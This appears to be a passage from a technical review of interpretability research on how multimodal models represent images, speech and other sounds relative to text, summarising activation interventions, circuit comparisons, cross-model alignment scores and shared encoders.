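Wu and colleagues then used colour words to change what Chameleon reported. They gave the model an image with two colours, such as red and blue. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states at the positions of the red part with the output vector for "green" minus the one for "red". The intervention counted as a success only if Chameleon then named both green and blue, which ruled out cases where it simply said "green" for everything. At the best layer, it succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

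The audio experiment closest to the colour experiment is the one in which adding animal names changed SALMONN's answers about whether an animal was a mammal. SALMONN had to draw an inference from the added word, while Chameleon only had to name the new colour. But the colour experiment changed one part of the input and left the other intact. Both experiments show that later layers can use a written word's direction, but not that the original input had activated it.

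### Image positions resemble text from deeper layers

*LatentLens* provides some evidence about how images become interpretable so early. Its main experiments combined three text models with three image encoders and trained only the adapter between them. The method found interpretable descriptions for most image positions in every layer, including the first. This held even for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, although the models that used it produced worse captions (4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the other encoders).

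Ye and colleagues found a similar result when they compared speech encoders, so training an encoder on text seems to help with both images and speech but not to be essential for either.

The text states closest to an image position often came from a deeper layer than the image position. For image positions at the input, the closest text states typically came from around layer 8 or 16 of the text model. The adapter had apparently learned to produce states closer to a word in context than to an entry in the model's table of words. LatentLens did not test whether this resemblance affects the model's answers.

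Speech looks different from images in Hsu and colleagues' measurements, where Qwen2.5-Omni's speech states came to resemble text only in the middle layers. But they used CKA, whereas LatentLens searches for the nearest individual states and always returns some match. Running both methods on one omni model would show whether the difference between speech and images is real.

### Separate circuits for text and images

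Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether models use the same components to perform a task on text and on images. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and neurons, at particular positions, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. They built a text version and an image version of five tasks. In the counting task, the model counted a type of object in either a written list or a picture. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the sentiment of a scene.

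For each task, Nikankin and colleagues estimated how much each component contributed to the model's preference for the right answer. They kept enough of the most important components to form a circuit that reproduced at least 80% of that preference. They then compared the text and image circuits in three models, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3. In the table, 0 means the circuits overlap no more than random circuits of the same size would, and 1 means they are identical.

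| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| The image or its text equivalent | About 0 | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 0.12 | Little effect |
| The last position, before the answer | 0.38 | Little effect |

The low overlap at the question is surprising because the question is text in both versions. But the components for one version could replace those for the other with little loss. Different components can evidently do the same job, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a model handles two modalities differently. This also applies to the modest neuron overlaps that Lin and colleagues found between audio and text. At the image itself, however, both tests suggest separate processing.

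Nikankin and colleagues also compared the hidden states of images with those of equivalent texts at the same layer. Similarity rose slowly and peaked late in the network, after much of the information had moved to the question and answer positions. This is compatible with the finding in *LatentLens* that image positions are readable from the start, because an image state at the first layer can resemble text states from layer 16 without resembling those from the first layer. *LatentLens* describes this pattern in Qwen2-VL, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues tested.

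To test whether the delay matters, they copied image states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model process them again. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap between images and text. Part of the increase could come from extra processing or choosing the best pair of layers for each case. But the same procedure usually helped less with text, so late alignment probably accounts for some of the gap.

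Audio may also align with text too late in the model. In Qwen models, Mousavi and colleagues found that speech matched words best in late layers, and Chen, Huang and Lee found that information from recordings was slow to reach the text positions. Copying late audio states back into earlier layers would test whether the delay also harms answers about speech and other sounds.

### Models that never trained together

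Researchers can also compare models that don't share a backbone. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable models trained on different kinds of data develop similar representations because the data describe the same world. If so, a text model and an image model would both group trains with other trains, even if neither was trained on the other's data.

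Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, re-examined this idea for images and text. They took 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they used an image model to find the ten most similar images, and a text model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the proportion of those ten captions that belong to the ten similar images. Lists chosen at random would score about 0.01.

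| Models compared | Highest overlap |
|---|---|
| Image and text, short Wikipedia captions | 0.14 |
| Image and text, cleaner captions | Above 0.3 |
| Two text models, Wikipedia captions | About 0.5 |
| Two image models, Wikipedia images | 0.54 |

Image models and text models clearly share some structure, but models of the same modality share much more. The score for two text models doesn't measure how similar two languages are, because both models process the same captions.

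Caption quality had a large effect. Text models that did better on a general knowledge exam also matched the image model more closely, and this correlation was stronger with detailed, accurate captions (0.66) than with the Wikipedia captions (0.46). Performance on mathematics problems didn't significantly predict the match, as we might expect if the shared structure mainly concerns objects and scenes.

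The separately trained models also outscored CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned to place each image near its own caption. That training doesn't guarantee that an image's other neighbours will be the same in both modalities. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an image and its caption have similar vectors.

Herbst and colleagues did not test audio. In the closest audio studies, Ngo and Kim found only a loose match between text models and separately trained sound models, and Wang, Isola and Cheung found that sound overlapped less with text than images did, using a neighbour score like this one. Poor sound captions may account for part of the difference, since poor captions also lower the score for images.

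Herbst and colleagues could reduce the vectors to about 100 dimensions and keep most of the match between images and text. Zhu and colleagues needed a similar number of paired directions for sounds and captions in CLAP. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the methods differ and CLAP learned from matched pairs, but in both cases the match involved only a small part of each vector.

### One encoder for images and sound

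In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put images, video and audio through the same transformer layers. They started from SigLIP 2, an image encoder, and gave sound its own input stage, which preserves the full range of frequencies at each moment. They then trained the encoder to match all three kinds of input with text descriptions. Every update combined examples from each modality so that none dominated training.

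The shared encoder ranked the right recording or caption first in 42.2% of cases on AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds. The best specialist audio model scored 41.7%. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the shared encoder scored 83.1%, compared with 84.1% for an image-only version of SigLIP. Layers that began as an image encoder can therefore learn to process sound while losing little of their ability to recognize images.

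Whether sound and images help each other is less clear. Sun, Wang and colleagues report that joint training improved each modality, but their main results compare the encoder with other teams' models, not with versions of their own trained on one modality. They also adjusted the similarity scores only for audio, which makes the encoder's narrow lead on AudioCaps less certain. Sound and images can also share layers without sharing features, since a model could represent a bark and a photograph of a dog with different directions in the same layer.

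### Does the simple ordering hold?

The results support only parts of the ordering that would be expected if similarity to text depended mainly on modality. In that ordering, written languages are closest to one another, followed by speech, other sounds and then images.

Whether a model represents a text more like its translations or more like a recording of it depends on training. The closest translation was usually more similar to the text than the recording was in SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, but not in SONAR, which was trained to match speech with text. The amount of training data can also reverse the order, as with spoken German and written Wolof.

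Speech matches text more closely than other sounds do when the comparison concerns words, and only speech has produced an approximate transcript inside a model. Speech has no general advantage for other properties of a recording. In two of Lin and colleagues' three models, for example, neurons for animal sounds overlapped with text more specifically than neurons for a speaker's emotion did.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that sound is closer to text than images are. Text models matched image encoders better than they matched a sound encoder, and emotion probes transferred to text equally well from images and from speech. On OmniBench, models gained far more from descriptions of audio than from descriptions of images, which suggests, contrary to that idea, that they were already making better use of the images. The difference may come from training, because image data and image encoders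 are more plentiful.

Pictures of text do not fit this ordering. When an image contained written words, such as "couch", LatentLens found those same words at the corresponding positions, which is much closer to latent transcription than to naming objects in a scene. But with the DINOv2 encoder, which was trained without text, the method gave only general words such as "screenshot".

A photograph of a sign reading "the train is late" could therefore have more in common with the passenger's spoken sentence than with a photograph of a train, and the rumble of the train could have more in common with the photograph of the train than with the sentence. In these examples, whether the input contains words predicts how the model represents it better than whether it is sound or an image.
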